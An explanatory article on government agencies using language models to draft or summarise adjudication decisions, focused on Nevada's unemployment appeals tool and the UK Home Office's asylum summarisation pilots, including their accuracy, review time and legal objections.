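# AI-drafted decisions in administrative adjudication and the application of discretionary legal standards

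## How agencies decide cases and where a machine draft enters

In administrative adjudication, a government agency or tribunal, rather than an ordinary court, decides individual cases. An agency adjudicates when it awards or refuses a disability pension, a visa, a building permit or a tax refund. The adjudicator, the official with legal authority to decide the case, may be an examiner, a referee, a caseworker, a tribunal member or an administrative law judge. Federal agencies in the United States alone decide millions of cases a year, according to the *Statement of Principles for Administrative Adjudication* (2024). The statement is a draft guide from the chair's office of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure.

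Some agencies now use a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write the findings, the reasons or the whole decision. An official then accepts, changes or rejects this machine draft. But many cases depend on phrases such as "good cause" or "undue hardship", which leave room for judgement. It is unclear whether a model can apply such phrases fairly, or what evidence would show that it does. It is also unclear whether an official who signs a stack of drafts has really decided the cases in it.

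### One claim, from filing to court

In an invented case, a woman has worked in a warehouse for three years. Over one winter, the evening crew shrinks from nine people to five. The remaining workers stack pallets in front of a fire exit because nobody has time to move them, and a falling load narrowly misses her. She complains to her shift supervisor, twice by her account and once by his, and neither writes anything down. Two weeks after the near miss, she quits without another job to go to and claims unemployment benefit. The employer replies that it was trying to hire, that it runs a safety hotline, and that she never called it.

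Suppose the warehouse is in Nevada, where machine drafting has also reached the unemployment appeals office. Under the unemployment chapter of Nevada's statutes, the agency uses wage records to work out whether she has earned enough to qualify and how much she would receive each week. It notifies the employer of the claim and the reason she gave for leaving, and the employer has 11 days to send the facts it knows. Agency staff then make a first determination. If they refuse benefits, the written notice must give the reasons and the length of the disqualification.

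Most workers who quit are denied unemployment benefits at this stage, at least in Oregon, which publishes its counts. The State of Oregon's *Nonmonetary Determinations Activity* (2025) lists 3,772 determinations on voluntary quits in the third quarter of 2025, of which 2,980, or about four in five, were denials. For discharged workers, 2,621 of 7,426 determinations were denials, roughly a third.

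The warehouse worker has 11 days to appeal to a referee, a salaried examiner whom the statute calls an Appeal Tribunal. The referee holds a hearing, often by telephone. The statute requires the referee to "inquire into and develop all facts bearing on the issues", and exempts the hearing from the ordinary rules of evidence. Hearsay is admissible, and the referee decides how much weight to give it. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training & Rehabilitation's *Appeals Handbook* (2018), a guide for claimants and employers that has no legal force, adds that the referee judges whether witnesses are credible. If two accounts conflict and the evidence favours neither, the burden of proof may decide the issue. An employer who alleges misconduct has to prove it, and a worker who quit has to prove good cause by the greater weight of the evidence. So if it matters whether she complained once or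 twice, and the referee cannot tell, she may lose on that point.

The testimony, documents and submissions make up the record. In most trial-like proceedings, the adjudicator may base findings of fact only on what the parties produced in the hearing process, plus a few matters the agency may formally take as known. ACUS calls this the exclusive record principle. It bars the adjudicator from relying on facts learned privately or invented by a drafter.

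The parties to a Nevada unemployment appeal learn the result from the referee's written decision, which is mailed some time after the hearing, according to Nolo's self-help guide *How to Appeal an Unemployment Denial in Nevada*. The natural place for a machine draft is in that interval, after the evidence is in and before the decision is written.

The Board of Review hears appeals from the referee's decisions. The governor appoints its three members to represent labour, employers and the public. The Board must hear an appeal if the referee changed the original determination, but may decline if the referee upheld it. It works mostly from the evidence that the referee collected. A district court can review the Board's decision only on questions of law. It must accept the Board's findings of fact if some evidence supports them and nobody committed fraud. Few cases go past the first level of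 appeal. The State of Oregon's *Benefit Appeals* (2025) shows 1,183 decisions at that level in November 2025 and 41 at the level above. Most claimants who appeal receive only one written appeal decision, and a mistaken finding of fact in it will probably stand.

### Rules, standards and open texture

A rule is a legal test that an official can apply with little judgement. Nevada's 11-day limit is one example. In counting the days, the statute excludes the day of mailing, and also the last day if it falls on a weekend or holiday. Benefit formulas are rules as well. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026), Alabama's weekly benefit is one twenty-sixth of the average of a worker's two highest-paid quarters, with a minimum of $45 and a maximum of $275. If those quarters average $5,200, any official would calculate a benefit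 of $200.

An open-textured standard is a test whose words do not settle every case. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart brought the phrase "open texture" into legal theory, taking it from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Hart's example was a rule that bars vehicles from a park. According to Bix's (1991) account of *The Concept of Law*, Hart held that a legal rule characteristically has a core of plain meaning, and that hard cases often depend on how far a general term reaches. A family car is clearly a vehicle, but a bicycle may or may not be, and the wording of the rule does not settle which (*Finding Wittgenstein*). Around the core is what Hart called a penumbra, where the official has to make a choice that the text does not dictate. Part of Hart's explanation was that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and have not decided what they want done about an unexpected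 one until it arises.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought this conceded too little. His counterexample was a working military truck that some citizens want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is not clear that the rule should keep it out. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller used the case to insist that the language of a rule could never determine an outcome by itself. If Fuller is right, no group of cases can safely be decided on wording alone. Hart's picture seems closer to daily agency work, in which most late appeals are simply late. But legislatures have partly accepted Fuller's point. The sentence after Nevada's 11-day limit adds a standard to the rule by allowing an extension "for good cause shown". The agency's handbook gives the example of a claimant who was in hospital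 when the notice came.

The difference is one of degree, because some cases are doubtful even under a word like "vehicle" and some are easy even under "good cause." The wording of some real standards shows how much they leave open.

**Good cause to quit.** Nevada refuses benefits to a person who left work voluntarily "without good cause, if so found by the Administrator", who is the head of the agency. The disqualification section does not define the phrase further. Every state has a similar test, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Nonmonetary Eligibility*, a survey of state law in 2021, but the definitions vary, and many states count only causes connected with the work. According to an older edition of the survey, even states with identical laws may interpret them quite differently. Good cause is commonly explained as a compelling reason that would move "a reasonable person" to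 leave in similar circumstances, in the words of NELP's *Unemployment Insurance Policy Advocate’s Toolkit*, a guide from a workers' advocacy group. Some states expressly recognise hazardous conditions as a cause. Nevada's handbook also has a heading "Exhaust Reasonable Recourse" among the work-connected reasons for quitting. The warehouse case is difficult because this wording does not settle whether a thin crew and a blocked exit were bad enough, or whether one or two spoken complaints were enough recourse.

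Nevada disqualifies a worker from unemployment benefits if the employer discharged the worker for "misconduct connected with the person's work". The handbook's definition covers an employee who "deliberately and unjustifiably" violates a reasonable policy, and also one whose carelessness shows a substantial disregard of the employer's interests. There must be an element of wrongfulness. The definition helps a referee, but its terms "unjustifiably", "reasonable" and "substantial" are themselves standards.

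**Credibility in asylum.** Under United States immigration law, the adjudicator judges an applicant's truthfulness on "the totality of the circumstances". The law lists factors the adjudicator may consider, including demeanour, candour, plausibility and consistency between statements. An inconsistency may count against the applicant even if it does not go to the heart of the claim. The adjudicator decides how much weight to give an inconsistency such as a wrong date.

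According to the U.S. Department of Labor, New York accepts that a worker may quit when an "undue family hardship" prevents him or her from taking a particular shift. The word "undue" implies that some family hardship is not enough to justify quitting.

Legislatures can narrow a standard without turning it into a rule. Nevada lists factors the agency must consider when deciding whether refused work was "suitable", including risk to health and safety, training, earlier earnings and length of unemployment, but does not assign them weights.

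### Discretion over the outcome

Judging whether a standard is met is different from choosing among lawful outcomes, which is what administrative lawyers usually call discretion. Nevada's statute requires both. If the warehouse worker lacked good cause, she cannot receive benefits until she has earned at least her weekly benefit amount in each of ten weeks, and the referee cannot reduce that number because of hardship. Had the employer fired her for misconduct, the agency would also have had to set the number of weeks, up to 15, "according to the seriousness of the misconduct". American asylum law combines the two tasks differently. The government "may" grant asylum to an applicant who meets every legal condition, but it does not have to.

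The terms are easily confused because Hart also used "discretion" for choices in the penumbra, but the tasks are worth keeping apart because they go wrong in different ways. A draft that finds good cause on evidence that cannot support it is mistaken. If a draft sets nine weeks for an offence where a colleague would have set six, both figures are lawful, and the objection is unequal treatment. Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, explains that under European law discretion allows several lawful outcomes in a case, but an authority must treat similar situations alike unless it has an objective reason not to. It may also change its practice when technology, law or society changes, so past decisions cannot bind it permanently.

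### What a decision contains, and who writes it

Nevada's referee has to issue findings of fact and conclusions of law, "separately stated", and tell the parties how to appeal. ACUS recommends both findings and conclusions wherever the law gives a right to an evidentiary hearing, and a plain-language statement of the rationale where it does not. Reasons are the written explanation that links the evidence and the law to the outcome. In the warehouse case, a finding might be that the worker complained once, in January, and a conclusion would be that she left without good cause. The reasons have to explain why one complaint was too few when a fire exit was blocked.

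European Union law imposes a general duty to give reasons. According to Pesch, reasons let the person affected understand and challenge the decision, and they let a court review it. Having to write them also makes the official examine the case with care. A good text can serve the person affected and the court whoever wrote it, but the official's care is harder to preserve if somebody else does the writing.

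The judge who decides a case often doesn't write the decision, and this was true long before language models. Judges in disability appeals at the U.S. Social Security Administration commonly decide the case, then give written instructions to a decision writer, who produces the text. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, a staff attorney commonly studies the file and prepares a full draft for the judge to sign. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommends that an agency's case management system record who assisted with steps such as "evaluating evidence, writing decisions." The disability judge chooses the outcome before drafting starts, while the veterans' judge may first see a worked-out position in the draft. The same distinction applies to machine drafts, which can come before or after the judge has chosen an outcome.

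### How a language model produces text

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. During training, a program repeatedly gives the model text with something missing, usually the next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Further training on human feedback steers it towards useful answers. To write a draft, the system takes in the instructions, the record and perhaps the statute, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the system favours likelier tokens. Suppose that after "the claimant left work" the model gives "with" a probability of 0.6 and "without" 0.4. At the standard temperature of 1, the odds are three to two. Halving the temperature squares the odds to nine to four, so the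 system picks "with" about 69 per cent of the time, and near zero it almost always does. The model then generates the following sentences to fit whichever word the system picked. Pesch, writing at the end of 2024, adds that nobody can trace with certainty how a given input led to a given output, and that models sometimes fabricate information. Many newer models also generate, token by token, pages of intermediate working before the answer, which has made them much better at problems with several steps.

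### Levels of machine help

Tribunals can use AI for tasks that are not part of deciding a case. *New Paper*, a post on Canadian law professor Paul Daly's blog Administrative Law Matters, mentions communicating with the public, assigning cases to members and sorting incoming files. When AI helps with the decision itself, its contribution ranges from trivial to nearly all of the work.

| Help from the model | In the warehouse case | What the referee does |
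|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Corrects the grammar of a finished decision | Everything of substance |
| Summarising | Condenses the hearing and exhibits to two pages | Finds the facts, applies the law, writes |
| Suggesting questions | Lists points to put to the supervisor, such as the date of the second complaint | Asks or ignores them, then decides and writes |
| Checking a human draft | Flags that the draft never deals with the hotline | Decides and writes, then reconsiders |
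| Drafting reasons for a chosen outcome | Turns "good cause, allow benefits" into findings and reasons | Chooses the outcome, then checks the text |
| Recommending the outcome | Produces a complete decision that allows or denies benefits | Accepts, changes or rejects it |

The order is only a rough guide to influence. A summary that omits the second complaint could affect the result more than a full draft that handles it correctly. ACUS recommends that agencies automate routine tasks that do not involve significant discretion, as long as the quality of decisions does not suffer. That description covers proofreading but not a recommendation on good cause.

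Drafts from the last two rows can look identical. Pesch describes a system for building permits that takes the applicant's documents and produces a complete draft with an explanation, which an official then issues, alters or replaces. In such a system, a separate component, such as a set of programmed rules, may determine whether to grant the permit, so that the language model only writes up the result. Alternatively, the language model may determine the result itself as it freely generates the text. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an essay on an Australian public law blog, raises concerns about a similar pairing. Predictive software matches a new case to the most similar past ones and recommends their outcome, and a generative model then supplies reasons that may read well but were not the basis for the recommendation.

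There is little dispute that models can write good reasons. *Vavilov and Generative AI* discusses the Canadian requirement that administrative decisions have transparent and intelligible reasons, and cites experiments in which models given the parties' submissions and the relevant law produced persuasive, legally grounded ones. Daly favours using models to improve the justification of decisions, but he worries about the "lazy decision-maker" who lets the model make the decision itself. He repeats this worry in Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn’t Make it Up*, while discussing a Quebec judgment of 2026. Letting someone or something without authority decide is called improper delegation, but a signed decision rarely shows whether it happened. A referee who found good cause and then asked for a write-up could send the warehouse worker the same letter as one who opened a finished draft and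 agreed with it.

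## Nevada's unemployment appeals, from hearing record to recommended ruling

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), which runs the state's unemployment programme, hired Google to build a tool that takes the record of an appeal hearing and drafts a full ruling, including a recommendation on whether the claimant should get benefits. No other state had such a system, according to Gizmodo's September 2024 report *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

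### The path of a case

The referee holds the hearing by Zoom, and software transcribes the recording, according to *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, a May 2025 article in the trade publication Route Fifty. The model receives the transcript and the case documents, which for the warehouse worker might be shift rosters and the employer's hotline log. The transcript doesn't capture the tone in which she and her supervisor spoke.

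DETR built its system with Vertex AI, a Google cloud service for adapting existing models, instead of training its own model. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation. For each new case, it searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeal rulings for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. For the warehouse worker, a good search would return the statute on quitting and some earlier rulings about unsafe workplaces. The model then generates the ruling from the record and these passages, so the result depends less on whatever Nevada law was in its training data. But if the search returns the wrong section of the statute, the model can still produce a fluent ruling based on it.

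The system recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim and includes its analysis. If the referee agrees, they sign and issue the ruling; if not, they revise the text, and DETR then investigates the discrepancy. The fullest recent account, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (March 2026), reports that two state workers take part in the process.

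Carl Stanfield, DETR's head of information technology, points out that the referees attended the hearing, "so they know what they're looking for". This gives them an advantage over a reviewer who has only the file. But the published descriptions of the workflow don't include a step where the referee writes down an outcome before opening the draft. Some referees will have made up their minds by the end of the hearing, but others may see the tool's answer before they decide.

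### What the ruling has to weigh

*Unemployment Insurance in Nevada* (Nevada Lawyer, 2021) reports that DETR takes "good cause" in *NRS 612.380* (Nevada Revised Statutes, 2022) to mean that the worker had "no other reasonable alternatives but to quit". The courts have added little to this. Nevada's Supreme Court upheld denials of benefits to a man who stopped coming to work after his employer changed how staff chose their shifts, and to a worker who left without a firm job offer and "simply wanted to live in California". *Quiet Quitting and the Clanking Scales of Justice* (Olshan, 2023) adds a 2018 case in which the court held that a worker who resigns rather than be fired lacks good cause. All three workers lost, so these cases give a drafter no example of a good reason for quitting.

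In the warehouse case, a draft has to settle whether conditions were bad enough, whether the hotline was a reasonable alternative that the worker failed to try, and whether a call would have changed anything while the employer was already trying to hire. Olshan, a legal aid lawyer in Nevada, gives the comparable example of a worker whose post-traumatic stress disorder is triggered by loud noise and whose boss refuses a request for earplugs or a quieter post. That worker might qualify for benefits because they explored the alternatives first. The warehouse worker complained too, but she may not have asked for anything so specific. Because there is so little case law, the past appeal rulings in DETR's database probably have a large influence on what the model writes.

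The draft must also account for an exception for domestic violence. *NRS 612.3755* forbids DETR to deny benefits to an otherwise eligible person who left a job to escape domestic violence and actively tried to keep the job. A claimant may mention a violent partner only once in a long hearing, and may not know that the exception exists.

A fired worker's appeal depends on whether the firing was for misconduct under the Nevada statute *NRS 612.385* (2017). Nevada's Supreme Court defines misconduct much as DETR's handbook does, excluding "ordinary negligence in isolated instances" and good-faith errors of judgement. A draft must therefore address whether the policy was reasonable, whether the worker broke it on purpose and with what excuse, and whether a careless act was isolated. If it finds misconduct, it must also set the penalty in weeks.

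Agencies do not always follow the test as written. Olshan reports that most casino employees fired for miscounting cash are denied benefits because the loss of money makes them seem more culpable, even though a miscount looks like ordinary negligence. A model that draws on past rulings would probably repeat this pattern, whether or not those rulings were right.

Credibility is harder to fit into the design. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) described the tool in an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), which lists judging witnesses among the tasks that referees will have more time for. But a complete draft ruling has to resolve conflicts in testimony. If the warehouse worker says she complained twice and her supervisor says once, the draft has to rest on one account or on the burden of proof. Either way, it contains a position on the witnesses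 before the referee has recorded one.

### The contract, the tests and the delay

DETR began talking to Google in 2023. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported that DETR had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals by June 2024, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic, and that officials hoped to have the tool working that summer. In August, the contract went before the state's Board of Examiners, which consists of the governor, the attorney general and the secretary of state.

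The Nevada Board of Examiners' *Public Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2024) lists a maximum price of $1,025,750, paid entirely from federal funds to Carahsoft, a technology reseller. The fees were $229,937.50 a quarter for development and $26,500 a quarter for support, so the maximum covered exactly one year. DETR bought the service under an existing statewide contract, so it did not seek competing bids. It cited the backlog and a shortage of staff. Edelman (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk*, put the cost at roughly $1.38 million, and by March 2026 it had grown to $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million.

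Before the board approved the contract, DETR had run dozens of tests on hearing transcripts, and its director, Christopher Sewell, had concluded that Google had "a solid product". Staff later ran old appeals through the tool to see whether it reached the right decision, and found that it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all of the documents in a case. Sewell told The Nevada Independent that both faults had been fixed, but that teaching the system to make accurate rulings "is taking a lot longer than we thought". The contract required state workers to judge nine out of ten decisions correct, but how much that result would show about the tool's accuracy depends on which appeals they tested and how they judged them. The launch was delayed by more than a year and a half because the tool was less accurate than the state wanted.

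A referee can catch a wrong citation by looking it up, but a missing document is harder to notice because nothing in the draft points to it and the referee has to remember the exhibit. DETR also hopes the tool will reduce legal research and help train new staff. Stanfield told Route Fifty that it can find law a referee "may never have seen before". A referee who is new to a law is also the least likely to recognise that it is the wrong one.

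### Whether the tool is in use

Published accounts conflict. A May 2025 Route Fifty article described the whole process in the present tense and reported that it had made approvals four times faster. DETR's award entry, written the same year for the national association of state chief information officers, listed a cut of up to 75 per cent in turnaround time and "significantly improved" consistency, but gave no number of cases, baseline or method. It also stated that DETR consistently exceeded Department of Justice timeliness benchmarks, although the federal agency that oversees state unemployment programmes is the Department of Labor.

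In March 2026, however, DETR was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it "in the coming weeks". This later account is more credible because it rests on an interview with DETR's director and explains the delay. The gains reported in 2025 probably came from trials or estimates, not from regular use on live appeals. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent that spring, described the tool as already rolled out, and it may well be in daily use by now. DETR does not appear to have published a launch date, a count of rulings, the share of drafts that referees revise, or the share that the Board of Review overturns.

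Most of the backlog that justified the contract was gone before the tool was ready. DETR had more than 40,000 pending appeals in 2023 and fewer than 5,000 by September 2024, when the state said the launch was still months away. Officials also defend the tool as preparation for the next crisis. Weekly claims in Nevada rose from about 20,000 to 200,000 during the pandemic, and Stanfield argues that the state could not just add people, because appeals need specialists who know the law. If the tool works, it might be worth having for a year like 2020 even if it is half idle in ordinary years.

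### Minutes saved and minutes added

In June 2024, DETR said that a referee took three hours on average to review a hearing and write the ruling, and that the tool could issue one in five minutes. The comparison leaves out the time a referee spends checking the tool's ruling. Stanfield put that time at three to five minutes in May 2025, but by March 2026 a DETR spokesperson put it at 10 to 30 minutes.

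According to the later figures, a ruling takes 15 to 35 minutes with the tool and from 10 minutes to several hours without it. A 10-minute case would take 5 to 25 minutes longer with the tool. Even if the five minutes of drafting are left out, because the referee can do other work meanwhile, the fastest review takes as long as writing the ruling without the tool. An average case, at three hours, would take about two and a half hours less. If that average is right, long cases take up most of the office's time, and the tool could save a lot of time overall. It would make sense to use the tool for long hearings and let referees write the short rulings themselves, but the published plans don't separate the two.

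Half an hour of review also covers the least in long cases. Stanfield says a hearing can last five hours. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, that produces a 45,000-word transcript, which takes about three hours to read. A referee who finishes in 30 minutes has checked the draft against memory and notes. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the time savings appear only "if the review is very cursory". This slightly overstates the problem, because a referee who was at the hearing need not read the whole transcript, and an AI draft saves the time it takes to write a long ruling. But the largest savings depend on the referee not going back to the transcript.

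DETR's claim of a 75 per cent reduction is more believable than its five-minute figure, since it would cut three hours to 45 minutes. But the award entry applies the 75 per cent to "decision turnaround time", which for a claimant means the wait for the letter. Referees have up to 30 days to issue a decision. If a case spends most of that time in a queue, faster writing shortens the wait only as much as it shortens the queue.

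### The dispute

The officials' main assurance is that a person signs every ruling. Sewell says DETR has to have "human review with everything that we do". A governance committee was to meet weekly during development, and quarterly after launch, to look for bias and invented content. Under the contract, Google cannot access information that identifies claimants or use the confidential data for other purposes. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, read the contract and security documents and thought the platform itself was secure. He was more worried that reviewers would trust the tool too much, a problem known as automation bias.

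Other critics expect the same thing. State senator Skip Daly predicts that staff will "get comfortable with" the tool. Michele Evermore, a former official at the U.S. Department of Labor, worries about referees who only have to tick a box while under pressure to clear cases. Bryan Driscoll, the human resources consultant who wrote the *Wrong answers, faster* column, adds that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes the bottleneck in a process built for speed. The workflow gives his point some support, because revising a draft sets off an investigation and signing one does not. DETR needs those investigations to find faults, but they also make agreement the easier choice for a busy referee.

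The other complaint is about consent. Nevada does not ask claimants whether a model may draft their rulings, and Driscoll writes that they cannot opt out and may not be told. State senator Dina Neal, whose bill on AI oversight failed in 2025, objects that the state is contracting away citizens' rights "without their consent, without their knowledge". The objection about knowledge seems stronger than the one about consent, since claimants have never had a say in who helps to write a decision. A claimant who knew that a model had drafted the ruling would have a reason to check that it cites the right statute and mentions every exhibit, and could raise any mistake with the Board of Review. Neal plans to bring her bill back in 2027.

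In The Nevada Independent's *You're mad at policy, not AI*, IT manager David Colborne argues that software cannot rescue a programme buried in rules, though he does not oppose the tool. He recalls that New Jersey's labour commissioner once brought a box holding 7,119 pages of federal unemployment regulations to a hearing. Colborne's argument fits deadlines and benefit formulas better than it fits good cause, which is difficult because Nevada law gives a drafter so little text to work from. Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the Department of Labor, says a state should adopt such a tool only after establishing that it is "as good as or better than a human". DETR does not appear to have published such a comparison.

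## How errors enter the facts of a draft

An adjudicator can apply a standard fairly only to the right facts, and one who works from a machine draft or summary gets many of those facts from the model. A generous reading of "good cause" will not help the warehouse worker if the draft leaves out the blocked fire exit. Nevada's testers had this problem when their tool failed to gather information from all of the documents in a case.

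### Invention, misattribution, emphasis and omission

The best-known error is invention, often called hallucination. A draft might report that the supervisor offered the worker a day shift, although no witness mentioned such an offer. The model generates likely words, and an offer of other work is likely to appear in a ruling about someone who quit. The invented offer would probably lose the worker her case, because she would seem to have refused a reasonable alternative.

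Misattribution is the assignment of a real statement to the wrong person or a real document to the wrong file. In the warehouse case, the supervisor testified that the worker complained only once. If the draft attributes that testimony to the worker, she appears to have conceded the point, and the referee no longer sees a conflict in the evidence.

A draft can also mislead through emphasis, even when every statement in it is true. "She complained twice and left after a load nearly hit her" and "She claims to have complained twice, but admits that she never called the hotline" are both accurate, but the second makes her sound evasive. In asylum cases, where the claimant's own account may be most of the evidence, a few words like "claims" and "admits" could change a finding on credibility.

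Omission is the hardest error to see from the draft alone. A reader can check each sentence of the draft against its source, but to find a missing fact, they have to go through the record and ask whether each item should have been included, which is the work the draft was supposed to save. References to the record don't solve this, because a draft with a correct reference after every sentence can still lack a fact that would have changed the result.

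Omissions can also distort the facts that remain in a draft. Suppose an asylum claimant says early in an interview that the police arrested her in March, then an hour later checks a document and corrects the date to May. A summary that includes both dates but omits the correction makes her mistake look like an inconsistency in her account.

A two-page summary of a 50-page transcript has to leave out nearly everything, so not every omission is a mistake. Because the legal test determines which facts matter, choosing what to keep is a small part of applying that test. In the warehouse case, the hotline matters only because Nevada adjudicators consider whether a worker had a reasonable alternative to quitting.

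### The Home Office pilots

Some of the best public evidence on these faults comes from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, which decides asylum claims. To judge whether a claimant's fear of persecution is well founded, a caseworker needs to know what the claimant said at interview and what conditions are like in the country they left. The Home Office has a language-model tool for each. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the interview transcript, and Asylum Policy Search, a chat-based assistant, finds and summarises the department's notes on particular countries. Both tools supply facts to the caseworker, who writes the decision.

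The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (April 2025) compared caseworkers who had a tool with those who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
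| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Byline Times (2025) reported that the department told journalists its new tool would save 44 years of working time. The pilots are weak evidence for that figure, because the department picked available offices rather than representative ones and the caseworkers logged their own times. The department also acknowledged that it would need a larger sample to judge whether the tools were worth the money.

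The 23 minutes saved were 32 per cent of the time spent reviewing a transcript, so caseworkers took about 72 minutes without a summary and about 49 with one. Caseworkers with a summary may read the whole transcript faster because they already know the outline of the claim, and users did describe the summary as a refresher. Or they may skip parts of the transcript. The evaluation has no data on how much of each transcript people read.

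Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9 per cent of the summaries for being inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The evaluation doesn't give separate figures for inaccurate and incomplete summaries, or describe how serious the faults were.

This filtering weakens the evaluation's main reassurance. Assessors reviewed a sample of finished decisions and upheld a similar proportion in both groups, and the department concluded that the summaries had not affected the quality of decisions. But the caseworkers in the pilot received only the 91 per cent of summaries that had passed, so the result covers the tool's output only after the worst summaries had been removed. An assessor who looked only at the finished decision would also miss an omitted fact, for the same reason the caseworker did.

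Critics often quote a second figure, that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but this represents only six of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey. Twenty of the 26 felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 thought that it gave them the right amount of information. For the policy tool, 31 of 39 respondents were confident that its answers represented the country notes accurately, and two were not. These samples are too small to support much of an argument either way, and users' confidence is a poor guide to whether anything was omitted.

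The interviews have the same problem. No caseworker felt that a summary had influenced a decision, but someone who relied on a summary would not know if it had left out a fact that would have changed their mind. Some did complain that the summaries had no references to the transcript, which eliminated most of the time they might have saved. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

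The pilot was also too small to show whether the summaries worked equally well for different groups. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between caseworkers with and without the tool, but the department could not test this for every characteristic. The trade publication Computing reported that the department refused to give its equality assessment to Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology in public services.

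### The rollout

*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office gave policy search to all its asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and added the interview summaries in April 2026. The briefing is by a campaigner at the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, and a co-author from SOAS University of London. They report that both tools use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. That model was already old when the summaries went live, and a current one might make far fewer mistakes.

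Specialists checked every summary in the pilot, but not in live use. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation from October 2026, found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July, and that the error rate in these checks was higher than in the pilot. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the department checked 203 live summaries and 45 failed.

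The department's experts failed 45 of the 203 summaries, or 22 per cent, more than double the pilot's figure. If the department picked the 203 at random, the true rate is probably between about 16 and 28 per cent. The department has not published the experts' marking form, so they may have failed summaries for faults that the pilot's reviewers let through. But even if half of the 45 failures were trivial, about 11 per cent of summaries would still have serious faults, and nearly all of those would now reach a caseworker unchecked.

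Accounts differ on what checks caseworkers must make when they use a summary. In reply to a freedom of information request, the Home Office wrote that the decision-maker must still review the full interview transcript. Alsherif and Deen report that caseworkers don't have to verify the tools' output against the source. Both could be true, because an official can read a transcript without comparing the summary to it line by line. A caseworker may notice that the summary left something out by reading the transcript closely, but probably not by skimming it to confirm what the summary contains.

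Judges have also found that some refusals cited sources that did not exist. The Law Platform, a legal news site, reports the case of a Moroccan woman who said she had fled forced child marriage and years of domestic abuse. A senior judge found that key evidence the Home Office had cited against her was not real, and suggested that AI might have invented it. In Canada, *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports a Federal Court ruling that a "phantom" citation undermined an adjudicator's decision to take away a man's refugee status. A false citation does not by itself prove that a model wrote it, since people also copy references wrongly.

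### The legal opinion

In March 2026, the Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The opinion is advice to a campaigning client, not a ruling, but it is more moderate than the campaign around it. The barristers accept that the Home Office may lawfully use AI in asylum work if there are proper safeguards and a person makes the decision. They see no problem with a caseworker using a summary if the caseworker also properly considers all the source material.

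Their main argument rests on an asylum decision-maker's duty under English law to consider everything material, including the claimant's testimony and the evidence on the country. The duty falls on the person, so it isn't enough for a tool to have processed a fact if the caseworker never considered it. If the summary omits a threat that the claimant described, and the caseworker relies on the summary instead of the transcript, the decision may be unlawful even if the caseworker reasoned sensibly from the remaining facts.

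The barristers list several reasons to expect such gaps. Research has found that language models give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text, judge relevance differently from people, and struggle with ambiguity and implied meaning. Models have also been less accurate about cultures that English-language text covers poorly. These weaknesses could matter in an asylum interview, where a claimant may only hint at sexual violence, perhaps through an interpreter and in the middle of a long transcript. The studies date from 2022 to 2024, so they are better evidence about GPT-4o than about the models of late 2026.

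A court can strike down a decision that rests on a material factual error, and the barristers think the 9 per cent figure and the lack of references make such errors a significant risk. They also argue that the department had a duty to measure how often both tools were wrong before it adopted them. For policy search, the department seems to have measured only how confident users felt.

The third argument is about fairness and notice. Claimants can already get the transcript and recording of their interview, but the Home Office does not tell them that a model will summarise it and does not show them the summary. The barristers argue that claimants have a common-law right to know that the department is using AI and how, and to see the summary. Showing the summary to the claimant also makes practical sense, because she is the person most likely to notice an omission. She knows what she said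 and what she thought was important, and she or her lawyer could check a short summary in a few minutes.

The department answers that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". It gave a similar reason for not informing claimants, saying that the summary is only an additional aid. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), the responsible minister's written answer to Parliament, describes the tools as assisting "with the process of deciding asylum claims".

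The barristers agree with "cannot" as a matter of law but doubt "do not". They argue that if caseworkers had to consider all the source material carefully, it is hard to see where the time savings would come from. This goes a little too far, because people read faster when they know what to expect, and caseworkers with a summary still spent about 49 minutes on the transcript. But the department's answer doesn't address the objection about relevance, because a tool that cannot grant or refuse a claim can still affect which facts the official has in mind when deciding it.

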